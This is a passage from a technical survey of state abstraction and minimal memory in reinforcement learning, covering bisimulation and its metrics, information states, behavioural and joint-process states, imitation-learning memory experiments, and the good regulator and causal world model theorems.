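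An agent that already knows the best action for each group can use any of the five levels. If it still has to find those actions, Walsh, Li and Littman report in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* that planning on the groups gives an optimal policy at the first four levels but can fail to do so at the π* level.

Suppose the agent first chooses between two doors. The left door gives no reward and leads to room A, and the right door gives a reward of 1 and leads to room F. Pressing the button is best in both rooms, so the π* grouping merges them and a planner assigns both rooms the same value. The planner therefore chooses the door on the right for its immediate reward, and the agent earns 3 in total instead of the 10 it could have earned through the left door.

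The grouping can still express the best policy, which is to go left and press. A method that tries whole policies and compares the reward each one receives could find it, and Li, Walsh and Littman note that such methods may still work at this level of abstraction.

Q-learning estimates the value of each action from experience. After every step, it moves its estimate towards the reward just received plus the best estimated value at the next state. Walsh and colleagues report that when states are grouped, Q-learning converges to an optimal policy at the first three levels. At the a* level, its estimates may never converge. Rooms A and E share a group there, but the reward for leaving is 0 in one and 3 in the other, so the estimate for leaving depends on how often the agent visits each room. Those frequencies shift as the agent learns, but if it explores with a fixed policy, they stay steady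 and the estimates converge. The agent chooses correctly in either case, because any mixture of 0 and 3 is less than 10. With the π* grouping, Q-learning can converge to the wrong policy, as it would with the two doors.

Grouping states carelessly can create a need for memory even when the agent sees the world completely. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a world with four states and no randomness, where two of the states are grouped together. If the agent acts at random, a certain action from the merged group leads to a particular next group half the time, but knowing the previous step makes the result certain. If the agent repeats one action many times inside the merged group, it must remember how it entered, however long ago, to predict what follows.

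Good performance doesn't always depend on such predictions, though. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) shows that some groupings guarantee near-optimal behaviour even though the present group doesn't determine the probabilities of the next one. It also shows that dropping this requirement lets many more states merge.

### Bisimulation metrics

Exact bisimulation is fragile. If a press paid 9.99 in room B, the room could no longer join A. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) defines it as the unique function d for which

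d(x, y) = maxₐ [ |R(x, a) − R(y, a)| + γ W(x, y, a) ]

γ is the discount factor for delayed rewards. W is the Kantorovich distance between the two distributions over next states, which is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Starting with all distances at zero and applying the formula repeatedly produces values that converge to d.

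Suppose two states give the same reward now, but one leads to a jackpot state with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5. Otherwise, each leads to a state that gives no reward. The jackpot state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, the alternative gives 0 forever, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The distance between the jackpot and the alternative is 10, because it equals their reward difference of 1 plus 0.9 times the same distance. The two original states' next-state distributions differ by 0.1 of probability moved over a distance of 10, so the distance between the distributions is 1. Discounting this by 0.9 puts the original states 0.9 apart.

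The distance is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar, and it limits the difference in their prospects:

|V*(x) − V*(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

The two states in the example have values of 5.4 and 4.5, and the difference equals the limit. The limit can also be loose, as with rooms A and E. They are 3 apart because leaving gives 3 more reward in E, yet both have a value of 10 for an agent that presses the button. Like bisimulation, the metric counts differences in actions that no sensible agent would take.

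Computing the metric can take more computation than solving the original problem. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) gives a worst-case time of order n³ log n for a single Kantorovich distance, where n is the number of states, and the metric requires this distance for many pairs of states. Even-Dar and Mansour proved in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* (2003) that finding the smallest MDP within a given error of the original is NP-hard, although a fast algorithm can decide whether two MDPs are exactly equivalent.

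### From visible states to histories

In a partially observed world, the history can serve as the visible state, because the agent knows its history, and the current history and action determine the probability of each next history. All the groupings above therefore apply to histories too.

Subramanian and colleagues call a function of the history an information state if it meets Sinha and Mahajan's two conditions, one on expected reward and one on the function's own next value. This definition applies model-irrelevance to histories. The whole history meets both conditions, so an information state need not compress it. *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (2026) points out that a smaller state that supports planning need not be unique or minimal.

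An information state can be much simpler than a belief. Suppose the machine's owner can't see its condition without paying for an inspection. The belief state would be a probability for every possible condition. Subramanian and colleagues observe that it is enough to track the machine's condition just after the last inspection, repair or replacement, and the time since then. An agent can record these without knowing how fast machines wear out or what repairs cost, and then learn from experience when to inspect.

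They also allow for error. A compressed history is an approximate information state if its reward predictions are never off by more than ε and its predictions of its own next value are never off by more than δ, by some chosen measure of distance between probability distributions. An agent that plans as though these predictions were exact loses at most

2(ε + γρδ) / (1 − γ)

compared with the best use of the full history. The number ρ measures how strongly errors in the predicted next state can affect the calculated value. If δ is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, ρ is half the gap between the highest and lowest calculated values.

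With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and both errors at 0.01, the loss is at most 1.1 out of a possible 10. With γ = 0.99 and the same errors, the limit is 101 out of a possible 100, which guarantees nothing, because small errors can accumulate over a long future. For groupings of visible states, the formula still improves on an earlier analysis, because it grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ) rather than the cube.

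A program can estimate both errors from experience, so it can train a network to reduce them. But the guarantee holds only if the errors are limited after every history, and a low average error on training data doesn't ensure that.

### The box after three readings

In the short form of the box, let a correct bet win 1 and a wrong bet lose 1. After three readings, the values of the two bets are:

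| d | Value of betting on 1 | Value of betting on 0 | Best bet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.97 | −0.97 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 1 |
| −1 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| −3 | −0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |

Grouping by value gives four classes. The a* grouping also gives four, because d = 1 and d = 3 have the same best bet but different values. Only the π* grouping gives two.

Before the bet, the agent can only wait for the next reading, so waiting is the best action after every history and the π* grouping merges them all. When it bets, an agent with this memory has only its latest reading. It wins with probability 0.8, for an expected payoff of 0.6, whereas remembering three readings would raise the expected payoff to 0.792.

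The Q* grouping fails here as well. Waiting has an expected payoff of 0.88 after either two ones or two zeros, because the situations are mirror images, so the grouping merges them. If the third reading is a 1, the agent can't tell whether it has seen three ones or two zeros and a one, and the best bet differs between these cases. Its expected payoff is again 0.6.

This is consistent with the results for MDPs, where the agent sees the full state at every step and can work out its group afresh. If an agent has only its old group and a new reading, those must determine the new group. Starting from the four classes at the bet and splitting earlier groups until this holds gives one class before any reading, then two, three and four. The classes at each stage correspond to the possible tallies.

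The two conditions on an information state don't guarantee that the agent can update it. Suppose the bet always goes on the likelier value, and the agent only chooses between that bet and a sure payment. Its prospects then depend on the size of the lead, not on which value is ahead, and the size of the lead determines the probability of each next size. But an agent that has stored only "a lead of two" and then reads a 1 can't tell whether the lead is now three or one. Subramanian and colleagues list the ability to update as part of a stronger set of conditions.

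### Learning a state that predicts itself

Many reinforcement learning systems train a neural network to compress histories into states, using different training objectives. Ni and colleagues sorted these methods by the conditions their states would meet if training succeeded. They assumed throughout that the agent can update its state.

A state that predicts rewards and observations also predicts its own next value, because the next observation determines the update. A state that predicts rewards and its own next value is enough to work out Q*. Ni and colleagues add a converse: a state that gives Q* and predicts its own next value must also predict the reward. The reason is the equation

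expected reward = Q*(h, a) − γ × expected value of the best action at the next step

Such a state determines both terms on the right side, so it also determines the left side. A system that learns action values and learns to predict its next state therefore needs no separate model of rewards.

Predicting the next state is useless as the only goal, because a state that never changes can be predicted perfectly. Training can lead to this result because the network produces both the prediction and the state it should match, so it can reduce its error by making its states easier to predict instead of predicting better. The common remedy is stop-gradient, which treats the target state as fixed while adjusting the prediction. Ni and colleagues prove that this keeps independent features from collapsing into each other in a simple linear network whose predictor is always fully trained.

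Their experiments are consistent with this, although the networks were not linear. On simulated walking and running robots, networks with 50-number states lost many of their independent dimensions and earned less reward when training could also change the target. On a set of maze-like tasks, the only targets that preserved the dimensions were slowly moving averages of the network's past versions, even though the proof doesn't single out such averages.

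Too much compression can have the same result. *Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model* (2026) studies a process in which only the last two observations help predict the next one. With a moderate penalty on the amount of information kept, the best state consisted of exactly those two observations. A stronger penalty removed about 3% of the useful information, and an even stronger one left only a single state.

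Ni and colleagues also compared three kinds of agent. One learned its state only from the values of actions, while the other two also learned from prediction, one of the next state and the other of the next observation. All three used the same reinforcement learning algorithm in each comparison, so differences in reward came from how the state was trained.

On every simulated robot except the humanoid, agents that predicted their next state learned much faster than agents trained on values alone. The researchers then added between 16 and 256 irrelevant random numbers to each observation. The agents that predicted observations got worse much faster than those that predicted their own state, because they had to use part of their training to predict numbers that had no bearing on reward. Memory was not the problem, since independent noise leaves nothing to remember. The agents trained on values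 alone did worst, even though they did not have to predict the noise.

The order changed on 20 maze-like tasks with partial views and a reward only at the end. Agents that predicted observations did best, followed by those that predicted their own state, then those trained on values alone. The observations contained little noise, and predicting them gave the network something to learn from long before any reward arrived. So the smallest sufficient state may be a poor training target even when it would be the best state to end up with. The experiments measured how fast agents learned, but not how much each trained network remembered.

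More recently, Zhang and colleagues have extended the theory by showing that predicting rewards and predicting the next state are two parts of one condition: the map from the original system to the compressed one must preserve the original's dynamics. They use this condition to give a general proof of which properties carry over between the two systems, including value functions, safety conditions and bisimulation metrics. Researchers had often proved such results separately for each new variant.

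Agents that work through long tasks by calling software tools face this problem in practice, because their records soon become too long. *StateComp* (2026) trains a system to judge when it can replace an old step with a summary. An error message may determine the next repair, but its details no longer matter once the agent has found the cause and recorded it. The age of a step is therefore a poor guide to whether the agent still needs it. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) also defines what an agent must keep by the remaining computation. Its test, LACUNA, separately controls what later steps need, what the agent can access and whether it can reconstruct missing information. Ordinary memory tests usually can't distinguish an agent that kept the wrong information from one that kept the right information but failed to use it.

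### When the reward changes

A state built around one reward may be useless for another. If the agent sees the whole world, changing the grouping requires only computation. In a partially observed world, the agent may already have discarded the evidence it needs, like the agent that kept only the sign of d.

How serious this is depends on the grouping. Bisimulation preserves the transitions between groups, so it remains valid for any new reward that is the same for all states in a group. The four groups still work if the machine's owner changes the cost of repairs or the pay for running it. The coarser groupings can fail after much smaller changes. Rooms A and E share a group at the a* level, but if the reward for leaving rises by 8 in both, pressing is still the best action in A (10 against 8), while leaving becomes the best action in E (11 against 10).

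The coarser groupings also take more computation to find, because one generally has to solve the task before knowing which distinctions its solution requires. Walsh and colleagues consider this computation worthwhile if the grouping can be reused. They solve several tasks from a family and keep every feature of the state that mattered in any of them. In their example, a grid world has a colour and a counter that can each take d values. The Q* grouping keeps the position and the colour, since the colour affects the reward for one of the actions. The a* grouping keeps only the position, because that action is never the best one. The π* grouping keeps only the horizontal coordinate, and planning with it on a new task gives a suboptimal policy. The method can also miss a feature if it is used on few tasks or the new one is unusual.

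Another option is to leave reward out of the training. Allen and colleagues train a network to identify which action led from one state to the next, and to tell real pairs of successive states from false ones. Together, these tasks keep the network from mapping every input to the same state and encourage it to learn a state sufficient to predict the next one.

Dean and Givan's procedure can start from any initial grouping, so the choice between these positions is a matter of degree. Starting with states grouped by one reward leads to the coarsest bisimulation for that reward. If the initial grouping separates states that differ on any of ten rewards, the result works for all ten. If it separates histories that end in different observations, the result also predicts the observations, which brings it closer to the predictive state.

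Keeping distinctions that might matter for later rewards makes learning harder in the meantime, because the agent must learn about each group of situations from its own share of the data. Finer groupings represent the world more accurately, but coarser ones allow better estimates from the same experience (Jiang, Kulesza and Singh, 2015). With little data, an agent may do better with a state that omits distinctions relevant even to its present task.

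## The view that an agent need track only what its own behaviour depends on

An agent with a fixed policy doesn't have to learn about the world or compare plans, so it only has to remember what it needs to carry out the policy. For example, a night guard who walks the same round whatever happens only has to remember their place in the round. On this view, two histories can share an internal state if the agent would act the same way after both.

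As in the Myhill–Nerode theorem, two histories can share a state if and only if the agent would behave the same way after both, in its later actions as well as its next one. This means that, for every sequence of observations that might follow, the agent takes each sequence of actions with the same probability after either history.

The main attraction of the view is that it assumes little about the agent. The argument gives the least memory that the agent's behaviour requires, even if the agent has no goal or pursues its goal badly. Someone studying an unfamiliar agent can therefore apply it without first deciding what the agent is for.

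In the short form of the box, an agent that bets on whichever value it has read more often needs two states after the first reading, three after the second and two after the third. It needs two after the first because, if the next two readings are a 1 and a 0, it will bet on the value it read first. An agent that keeps the full tally also has two states and then three, but it has four after the third reading.

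Other policies need other amounts. In this table a correct bet wins 1 and a wrong bet loses 1:

| The agent bets on | States after one, two and three readings | Expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The value it read more often | 2, 3, 2 | 0.792 |
| Its last reading | 1, 1, 2 | 0.6 |
| Its first reading | 2, 2, 2 | 0.6 |
| 1 after an even number of ones, otherwise 0 | 2, 2, 2 | −0.216 |
| 1, always | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

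The size of an agent's behavioural memory does not measure its skill. The agent that tracks whether the number of ones is even or odd loses money on average, yet it needs as much memory as the agent that bets on its first reading.

### Watching and planning

Every count in the table comes from the same procedure. It groups histories by what the agent does next (wait, bet on 1 or bet on 0), then splits the groups until the current group and the next observation determine the next group. For the agent that bets on the more frequent value, the first step alone gives the π* grouping, which failed in the box. Splitting fixes that grouping and still keeps d = 1 and d = 3 together at the end.

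Sakcak and colleagues use this kind of splitting for filtering, where an observer doesn't act and only has to keep a label of the history correct. They treat planning as a different problem. A planning task specifies which histories count as success, but not which action to take after each one, so the designer must choose the internal state and the policy together.

Splitting the success labels doesn't solve the planning problem. Suppose a door opens if a robot presses the left button and then the right one, and the robot's only sensor shows whether the door is open. An observer needs only two states, open and shut, and can update them from the sensor alone. A robot with only these two states and no randomness would press the same button every time it found the door shut, so the door would never open. The robot needs a third state to record that it has just pressed the left button.

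The smallest memory for a task is therefore the least that any policy accomplishing the task needs. If an expected payoff of 0.6 is good enough in the box, the agent can bet on its last reading and store nothing until then. An earlier version of the robot paper, *The Limits of Learning and Planning* (2022), calls a system minimal if removing anything from it would make its tasks unsolvable. The agent that bets on its first reading is not minimal in this sense, because it could drop its memory and bet on the last reading instead.

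Sometimes the right policy needs almost no information about the world. Sakcak and colleagues cite Erdmann and Mason's 1988 work showing that robots can complete certain manipulation tasks without sensing. Such a robot can follow a fixed sequence of actions, so it only has to remember its place in the sequence. A predictive state for the same task might have to include the position of every part in the workspace.

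### Three channels

Baltieri and colleagues put the behavioural view and the predictive view into one framework. They call the way observations depend on actions the environment channel, and the way actions depend on observations the agent channel. When the agent and its environment run together, they produce a single stream of actions and observations, the joint process. Two histories h and h′ are equivalent

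for the environment if P(future observations | future actions, h) = P(future observations | future actions, h′)

for the agent if P(future actions | future observations, h) = P(future actions | future observations, h′)

for the joint process if P(future actions and observations | h) = P(future actions and observations | h′)

The environment and agent conditions must hold for every sequence after the conditioning bar. The environment condition gives the causal states of the predictive view, and the agent condition gives the behavioural state. Conditioning on future observations means that the comparison covers each sequence the agent might receive, not that the agent foresees them. The joint process has no input, because the agent chooses the actions and the environment supplies the observations. In each case the classes are the states of a unique smallest predictive machine.

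These machines can differ greatly in size, as their example of the reset-and-hold controller shows. The controller has three memory states, which we can call reset, first hold and second hold. In the reset state, it resets the bit and moves to first hold. In first hold, it holds the bit and takes a reading. It moves to second hold if the reading is 1 and returns to the reset state if the reading is 0. In second hold, it holds the bit again and then returns to the reset state regardless of the reading.

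The agent channel has three causal states, one for each memory state. The reset state differs from the others in its next action. First hold and second hold have the same next action, but if the reading is then 1, the controller holds again in one case and resets in the other.

The environment channel still has infinitely many causal states, but the joint process has only five. With readings that are right 80% of the time, as in the box, and d again standing for ones minus zeros since the last reset, they are:

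| Controller's memory | Tally d | Probability that the next reading is 1 | Share of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reset | any | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| First hold | 1 | 0.68 | 0.2 |
| First hold | −1 | 0.32 | 0.2 |
| Second hold | 2 | 0.765 | 0.136 |
| Second hold | 0 | 0.5 | 0.064 |

When the controller is about to reset, d may be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 3, but the new toss makes these differences irrelevant. So the controller and the bit can be in nine combinations of memory and tally, but only five joint states are needed to predict what they will do. Baltieri and colleagues show that if such combinations are enough to predict the joint process, the number that can occur is an upper limit on the number of joint states. Here the entropy of the joint state is about 2.10 bits, and the entropy of the agent's own state is about 1.52 bits.

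The difference matters when researchers look for a world model inside a trained network. A network's memory may predict the next observation very well while the network follows its usual policy. That memory could be a state of the environment, but it could equally be a state of the joint process, which predicts only the usual course of events. Baltieri and colleagues therefore want researchers to establish which channel a learned state belongs to before asking whether it is a belief.

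### Predicting only what the agent might do

Another approach still models the environment but limits which actions the model covers. Baltieri and colleagues define a support-restricted environment model, which predicts observations only for actions the agent has some chance of taking at that point. For any other action, the model returns a failure mark, and it returns the same mark for every query after that.

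In the example, the controller never holds more than twice in a row, so the restricted model never has to predict the result of a third hold. It has six states, one for each of the five joint states plus a failure state. A restricted model of the agent works the same way, with a failure mark for observations that can't occur. Here every sequence of readings can occur, so the restriction merges no states and the model has the controller's three states plus a failure state.

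Their main theorem is that the joint model determines the whole restricted environment model. Suppose two histories give the same probability to every future stream of actions and observations. The probability that the agent takes a given action next is then the same after both. If it is zero, the model returns the failure mark after both. If it is positive, the probability of an observation given the action is

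P(observation | action) = P(action and observation) / P(action)

and both terms on the right are the same after either history. Once the agent has taken the action and made the observation, the two histories still agree about everything that follows, so the argument applies again at the next step. The restricted model therefore has at most one state more than the joint model.

The restricted environment model can have fewer states than the joint model. Suppose an agent usually resets a bit in the morning and usually holds it in the afternoon, but sometimes does the opposite. The joint model must track the time of day to predict the agent's actions. The restricted environment model takes the action as given, so it needs to track only which actions are possible, and both are possible all day.

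That agent also shows how easily the saving is lost. Because it might hold the bit any number of times, its restricted model has infinitely many states, like the unrestricted one. The same would happen to the reset-and-hold controller if, one time in a million, it held the bit when it was due to reset. Its behaviour would barely change, but the restricted model would go from six states to infinitely many, and so would the joint model. The agent channel would still have three states.

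### The least memory that reproduces an expert

Li and colleagues study a robot that learns by imitating an expert whose behaviour depends only on things the robot could also have observed. They ask how little the robot can remember and still act with the same probabilities as the expert at every step.

On this view, the minimal state can be smaller than the agent's causal state for two reasons. It excludes information that is already in the current observation, and two histories are compared only on continuations that could follow both.

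The definition of compatible histories works backwards from the end of the task. At the last step, two histories are compatible if they end in the same observation and the expert acts with the same probabilities after both. At an earlier step, they must also remain compatible after every action and observation that could follow both.

For the agent in the box that bets on the more frequent value, this gives 0 bits after the first reading, because that reading is still visible. It gives 0.90 bits after the second reading and 0.63 after the third, because the agent can see its latest reading but must remember enough about the earlier ones to choose its bet.

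A compatibility relation is transitive if two histories that are each compatible with a third are always compatible with each other. Li and colleagues prove that if this holds at every step, the classes of compatible histories are the smallest memory. A robot that reproduces the expert cannot keep incompatible histories in the same state, because some continuation would require it to act in two different ways. So all histories that share a memory state and a current observation belong to a single class. The robot can also update the class without storing the full history, because compatible histories stay compatible as the task goes on. This memory has the least possible entropy at every step.

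The failure mark in the restricted models, however, separates two histories if an observation can follow one but not the other, even if the expert would act the same way after both. Li and colleagues define a relation stricter than compatibility that likewise requires the same continuations to be possible after both histories. It is always transitive and always gives a memory that works, but the memory may be larger than necessary. In one of their tasks, the mass of an object affects what the robot will observe but never what the expert does. The strict relation requires the robot to remember 1 bit about the mass, which compatibility does not.

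### Why the smallest memory may not be unique

Without transitivity, histories no longer fall into natural classes. In the example of the knock at the door, B can share a state with A or with C, but A and C cannot share one. If all three are equally likely, keeping them separate takes an entropy of 1.585 bits, while merging B with either A or C reduces this to 0.918 bits. Merging all histories linked by a chain of compatible pairs would put all three in one state, and the agent would lack the information it needs to answer the knock.

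Finding the smallest memory then means choosing how to group histories. Li and colleagues show that a grouping works if any two histories in the same group are compatible and are again in the same group after any continuation they share. The least memory at a given step is the lowest entropy of any such grouping. Several groupings may reach this minimum, and the machines they define may differ in more than the names of their states.

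*Minimizing the Number of States in Incompletely Specified Sequential Switching Functions* (Paull and Unger, 1959) studied this problem in circuit design. A specification may leave some of a circuit's outputs open, for instance because certain inputs will never arrive, and the designer can fill these gaps to save the most states. Different choices can lead to different smallest circuits. Pfleeger proved in 1973 that minimising the number of states in such machines is NP-hard. Li and colleagues minimise entropy instead and do not establish how hard that problem is, but their exact search soon becomes impractical. On the hidden-mass task, it takes less than a second with 4 possible masses, but with 16 it must consider more than ten million types of grouping at a single step.

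The size of the smallest memory can be known even when more than one memory has that size. Li and colleagues built a corridor in which an agent reads signs, walks down a hall, turns at a junction, walks down a second hall and turns again. A hidden drift pushes the agent sideways, but its position keeps revealing the drift, so the agent never has to remember it. This makes compatibility non-transitive. For each version they tested, with 3 to 13 possible drifts, they found a memory that worked with 2 bits in the first hall and 1 bit in the second, and a lower limit that matched those sizes.

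Several equally small machines may therefore fit an agent's recorded behaviour, with nothing in the record to favour one over the others. The unrestricted agent channel has a unique minimal machine, but that machine depends on what the agent would do after observations that never occur, which a record of ordinary behaviour doesn't contain.

### How much trained robots stored

Li and colleagues compared trained networks with these minimums. To know where each network kept its information, they let it carry only one of 16 codes from each step to the next. Training rewarded imitation of the expert and penalised information in the code. The researchers first checked that the code contained the distinctions the task required, because a small memory means little if the network can't do the task. Then they measured the code's entropy, given the current observation.

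This kind of measurement can easily miss information. In one test, researchers let a standard recurrent network keep its usual memory but measured only a code read from it. They found 1.06 bits on a task that requires 2, because the network carried the rest in the part they had not measured. A robot can also store a cue in its own posture or in the positions of objects. In one simulation, heavier objects landed a few millimetres further forward when the arm put them down, so later observations revealed the mass class 88.5% of the time. The researchers had to return each object to a fixed position before they could test the robot's own memory.

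One test used the task with the grasp side and the slot, which requires 2 bits, then 1, then none. In one version, the network chose the actions, a separate controller without memory carried out the movements, and extra training rewarded the network for predicting the two decisions. All 32 runs passed the memory test. They stored 2.03 to 2.09 bits before the grasp and 1.00 after it, and completed the task in at least 96% of attempts.

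Two other tasks test whether memory grows when the world has more hidden values but the expert's behaviour stays equally simple. In the mass task, the expert ignores the object's mass, so the robot needs 0 bits of memory while grasping it. In the display task, a number appears briefly. The expert chooses a grasp based on which quarter of the range the number is in and a slot based on which half, so the robot needs 2 bits until the grasp. For comparison, Li and colleagues trained other networks to also identify the hidden value (system identification) and gave them up to 1,024 codes.

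| Task | Possible hidden values | Bits required | Bits stored by imitation | Bits stored with system identification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mass | 4 | 0 | 0.10 | 2.25 |
| Mass | 32 | 0 | 0.06 | 5.22 |
| Mass | 512 | 0 | 0.03 | 8.71 |
| Display | 32 | 2 | 2.00 | 4.82 |
| Display | 128 | 2 | 2.02 | 5.56 |
| Display | 512 | 2 | 2.03 | 7.49 |

The imitators stayed close to the requirement, while the other networks stored more and more. With 512 masses, the imitators succeeded in 99% of attempts, and the networks that had to identify the mass succeeded in 19%. Those networks did worse because one small memory had to serve both the policy and system identification, not because of the additional information itself. When the researchers gave system identification a separate memory that the policy could not read, success rose to between 90% and 97%, even though that memory still held 4.1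 to 6.0 bits.

These results support the behavioural view by showing that a network can work with a memory near the minimum, but the conditions were favourable because the training penalised every unnecessary bit. A network trained without such a penalty may store far more than its behaviour requires, and its behaviour alone would not reveal the surplus.

### Small memories are hard to learn

Even with the penalty, training often failed to find the smallest memory, partly because of delays. In the memory chain, a standard test, the agent sees two or three bits, waits, and then has to repeat one of them. The memory needed doesn't depend on the length of the wait, but none of the 32 runs passed after a wait of 100 steps. In a maze where the agent sees a single cue and must turn accordingly 50 steps later, none of the eight plain networks with 16 codes succeeded, while all eight runs of an ordinary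 recurrent network with a memory of 128 numbers did.

Spare capacity makes learning easier even if the finished policy doesn't need it. A harder version of the display task requires 3 bits, so eight codes could be enough. With eight codes, none of 24 runs learned to store what the task required. With 16 codes, 15 runs did, and with 24 codes, 23 did. The successful runs still stored only about 3 bits.

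Li and colleagues got better results by also training the network to predict the expert's action at a random later step. This worked in 36 of 40 runs across five versions of the grasping task. Training the network to match the internal state of a teacher that had access to the whole history worked in only 3 of 40. The teacher can look up an old cue later, so its state during the wait doesn't have to contain the cue.

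Predicting future actions can lead a network to store more than it needs. With the longest wait, networks that made these predictions until the end of training stored 2.14 bits between the grasp and the placement, where 1 is enough. Much of the surplus concerned the robot's starting position, which slightly affects its later movements. Storage fell to 1.17 bits in networks that stopped making the predictions earlier and finished training with imitation and the penalty alone.

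Networks are also slow to discard information they no longer need. Once the memory chain shows which bit the agent must repeat, the agent needs only that bit. Successful networks that had stored two bits still held 1.91 bits on average, and those that had stored three held 2.69. The penalty did little to encourage forgetting, because the question appears only at the final step.

### Actions the agent never takes

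A state built from an agent's behaviour may contain nothing about what would happen if the agent behaved differently. Suppose that, just before a second hold, someone offers the reset-and-hold controller a bet that is worth taking only if it is at least 90% sure that the bit is 1. In 68% of cases the tally is then 2, and the bit is 94% likely to be 1. In the rest the tally is 0, and the probability is 50%. An agent that knew the tally would accept the bet when it was 2 and decline when it was 0. The controller has the same memory in both cases, and the best estimate it could make from that memory is 80%, so it would always have to decline. It also couldn't work out whether a third hold would be worthwhile.

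The restricted environment model retains the tally at this point, so it could be used to advise on the bet. But it would return a failure mark if queried about a third hold. The mark at least shows that the question can't be answered from the agent's ordinary behaviour, whereas a network trained on the same behaviour might give a confident guess.

This limitation can hurt an agent that only tries to copy what it has seen, because its own mistakes can put it in situations that its memory can't handle. In another of Li and colleagues' tasks, the robot lifts an object, judges its mass from how far the arm sags, puts it down, waits, and then grasps it from the side that suits its mass. Networks learned to store the mass while following the expert's movements, but when they acted for themselves they chose the correct side only about 30% of the time, against 25% by chance. In one rollout that the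 researchers examined, the network lifted the object badly, so the arm didn't sag in the way the network had learned to interpret. When the expert did the lifting and the networks took over afterwards, they chose correctly in 99% of cases after a short wait and 93% after a long one.

This limitation matters little to someone who wants to copy a finished agent in its usual surroundings, or to know the minimum state it must hold, but it is serious for a designer who expects the agent to change its plans. However, an agent that can replan already behaves differently from one that can't, if the observations used in the comparison include those that would make it replan.

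Suppose that, in the box, someone announces the odds after the third reading, and the agent makes the best possible choice to accept or decline, whatever the odds. Its behaviour then depends on the full tally, so it needs four states after the third reading instead of two. It still needs two states after the first reading and three after the second.

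## Does competence require a predictive state?

The belief state is enough for good control, because an agent that holds it can do as well as one that remembers its whole history. But an agent might also do well without it, through good habits or a strategy that happens to suit its world. To rule this out, a theorem has to show what an agent must know or remember given only that it does well, with no assumptions about how it works.

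### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970) made the best-known early attempt to answer this question in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They concluded that anyone who builds a successful regulator has to build a model of the system being regulated, and that the brain must work by modelling its environment.

In their set-up, a system is in some condition s, which varies by chance, and a regulator makes a response r. Together, s and r determine an outcome z. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of z.

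Suppose a heater responds to the weather, and the outcome is the room's temperature. On frosty days it sometimes picks a setting that gives 18 degrees and sometimes one that gives 20. Shifting some probability toward whichever setting makes the overall probabilities of 18 and 20 more unequal would lower the entropy of the temperature. An optimal heater therefore always produces the same temperature in the same weather. If several settings give that temperature, it can use just one of them without raising the entropy. So the simplest optimal regulator is a function from conditions to responses, which Conant and Ashby call a model of the system.

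This is a very weak sense of "model". If closing the shutters gives the same temperature in all weather, a regulator that always closes them counts as a model of the weather, although it ignores the weather. A room that is always freezing also counts as perfectly regulated, because its temperature has the lowest possible entropy. The proof assumes that the regulator sees the system's condition, so the regulator never has to infer or remember anything. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some equally successful regulators are not models and called these unnecessarily complex, but the only complexity their proof removes is needless randomness. A later commentary, *thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, judges the theorem correct but trivial.

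### A memory that must serve many tasks

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) repaired the argument in two stages. In the first, the regulator sees only some data about the system and maximises expected utility. If two pieces of data lead to the same posterior (the probabilities of the system's possible conditions, given the data), the regulator faces the same choice after both. A regulator that doesn't vary its actions needlessly will then act the same way after both, so its action depends only on the posterior. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends this version to outcomes that depend partly on chance.

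The regulator still might not compute a posterior, since a table that pairs each possible input with the right action would behave identically. Wentworth's second stage therefore adds memory. The regulator receives data x and stores a summary m. Later it receives more data y, which in effect specifies its task, and it must act on m and y alone. Wentworth assumes that it acts optimally, that m contains as little information as possible, and that the tasks are varied enough that, for any two different posteriors, some y requires different actions.

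Under these assumptions, m must be the posterior, up to a choice of encoding. As with predictive states, merging two different posteriors would cause a mistake in some task, and separating equal ones would waste memory. The agent in the box that hears the odds only after its third reading is an example, where y is the odds and m is one of its four possible beliefs.

But the conclusion depends on exact optimality. An agent allowed even a few mistakes might merge two posteriors whenever the difference between them rarely matters. To cover real agents, a theorem has to relate what the agent must know to its regret (how far its success falls short of the best achievable).

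### Coping with a changed environment

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a result of this kind in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, varying the environment instead of the task. Their agent has a fixed, known utility and makes one decision from partial observations. An experimenter intervenes on the environment, for example by forcing a variable to a set value or hiding an observation, and tells the agent what has changed. The agent must do well under every such intervention and every random mixture of them.

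If the agent's regret is always zero, its decisions determine a causal model of everything that influences its utility, including variables the agent never observes. The model specifies which variables affect which, and with what probabilities. If the regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and the model may lack weak causal links. The theorem holds for almost all environments. The exceptions require finely tuned conditions, such as a variable that changes how widely utility varies but not its average. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that a sufficiently accurate causal model is enough for low regret.

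The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a grower should cover a crop whenever the chance of frost exceeds 40%. In a simulation, the experimenter creates a cold front with probability α and otherwise prevents frost. If an optimal grower starts covering the crop at α = 0.5, the probability of frost given a cold front must be 0.8, because 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Other probabilities can be found in the same way with other pairs of interventions.

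The theorem requires that the decision not affect the environment, just as covering the crop doesn't affect the weather. That excludes most agents in a POMDP, because their actions change the world they face next. Richens and Everitt expected the result to hold without this restriction, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up called *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

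### Goals that expose a transition probability

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents whose actions do change the world. The world has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. Its policy is deterministic and takes a goal and the history as inputs.

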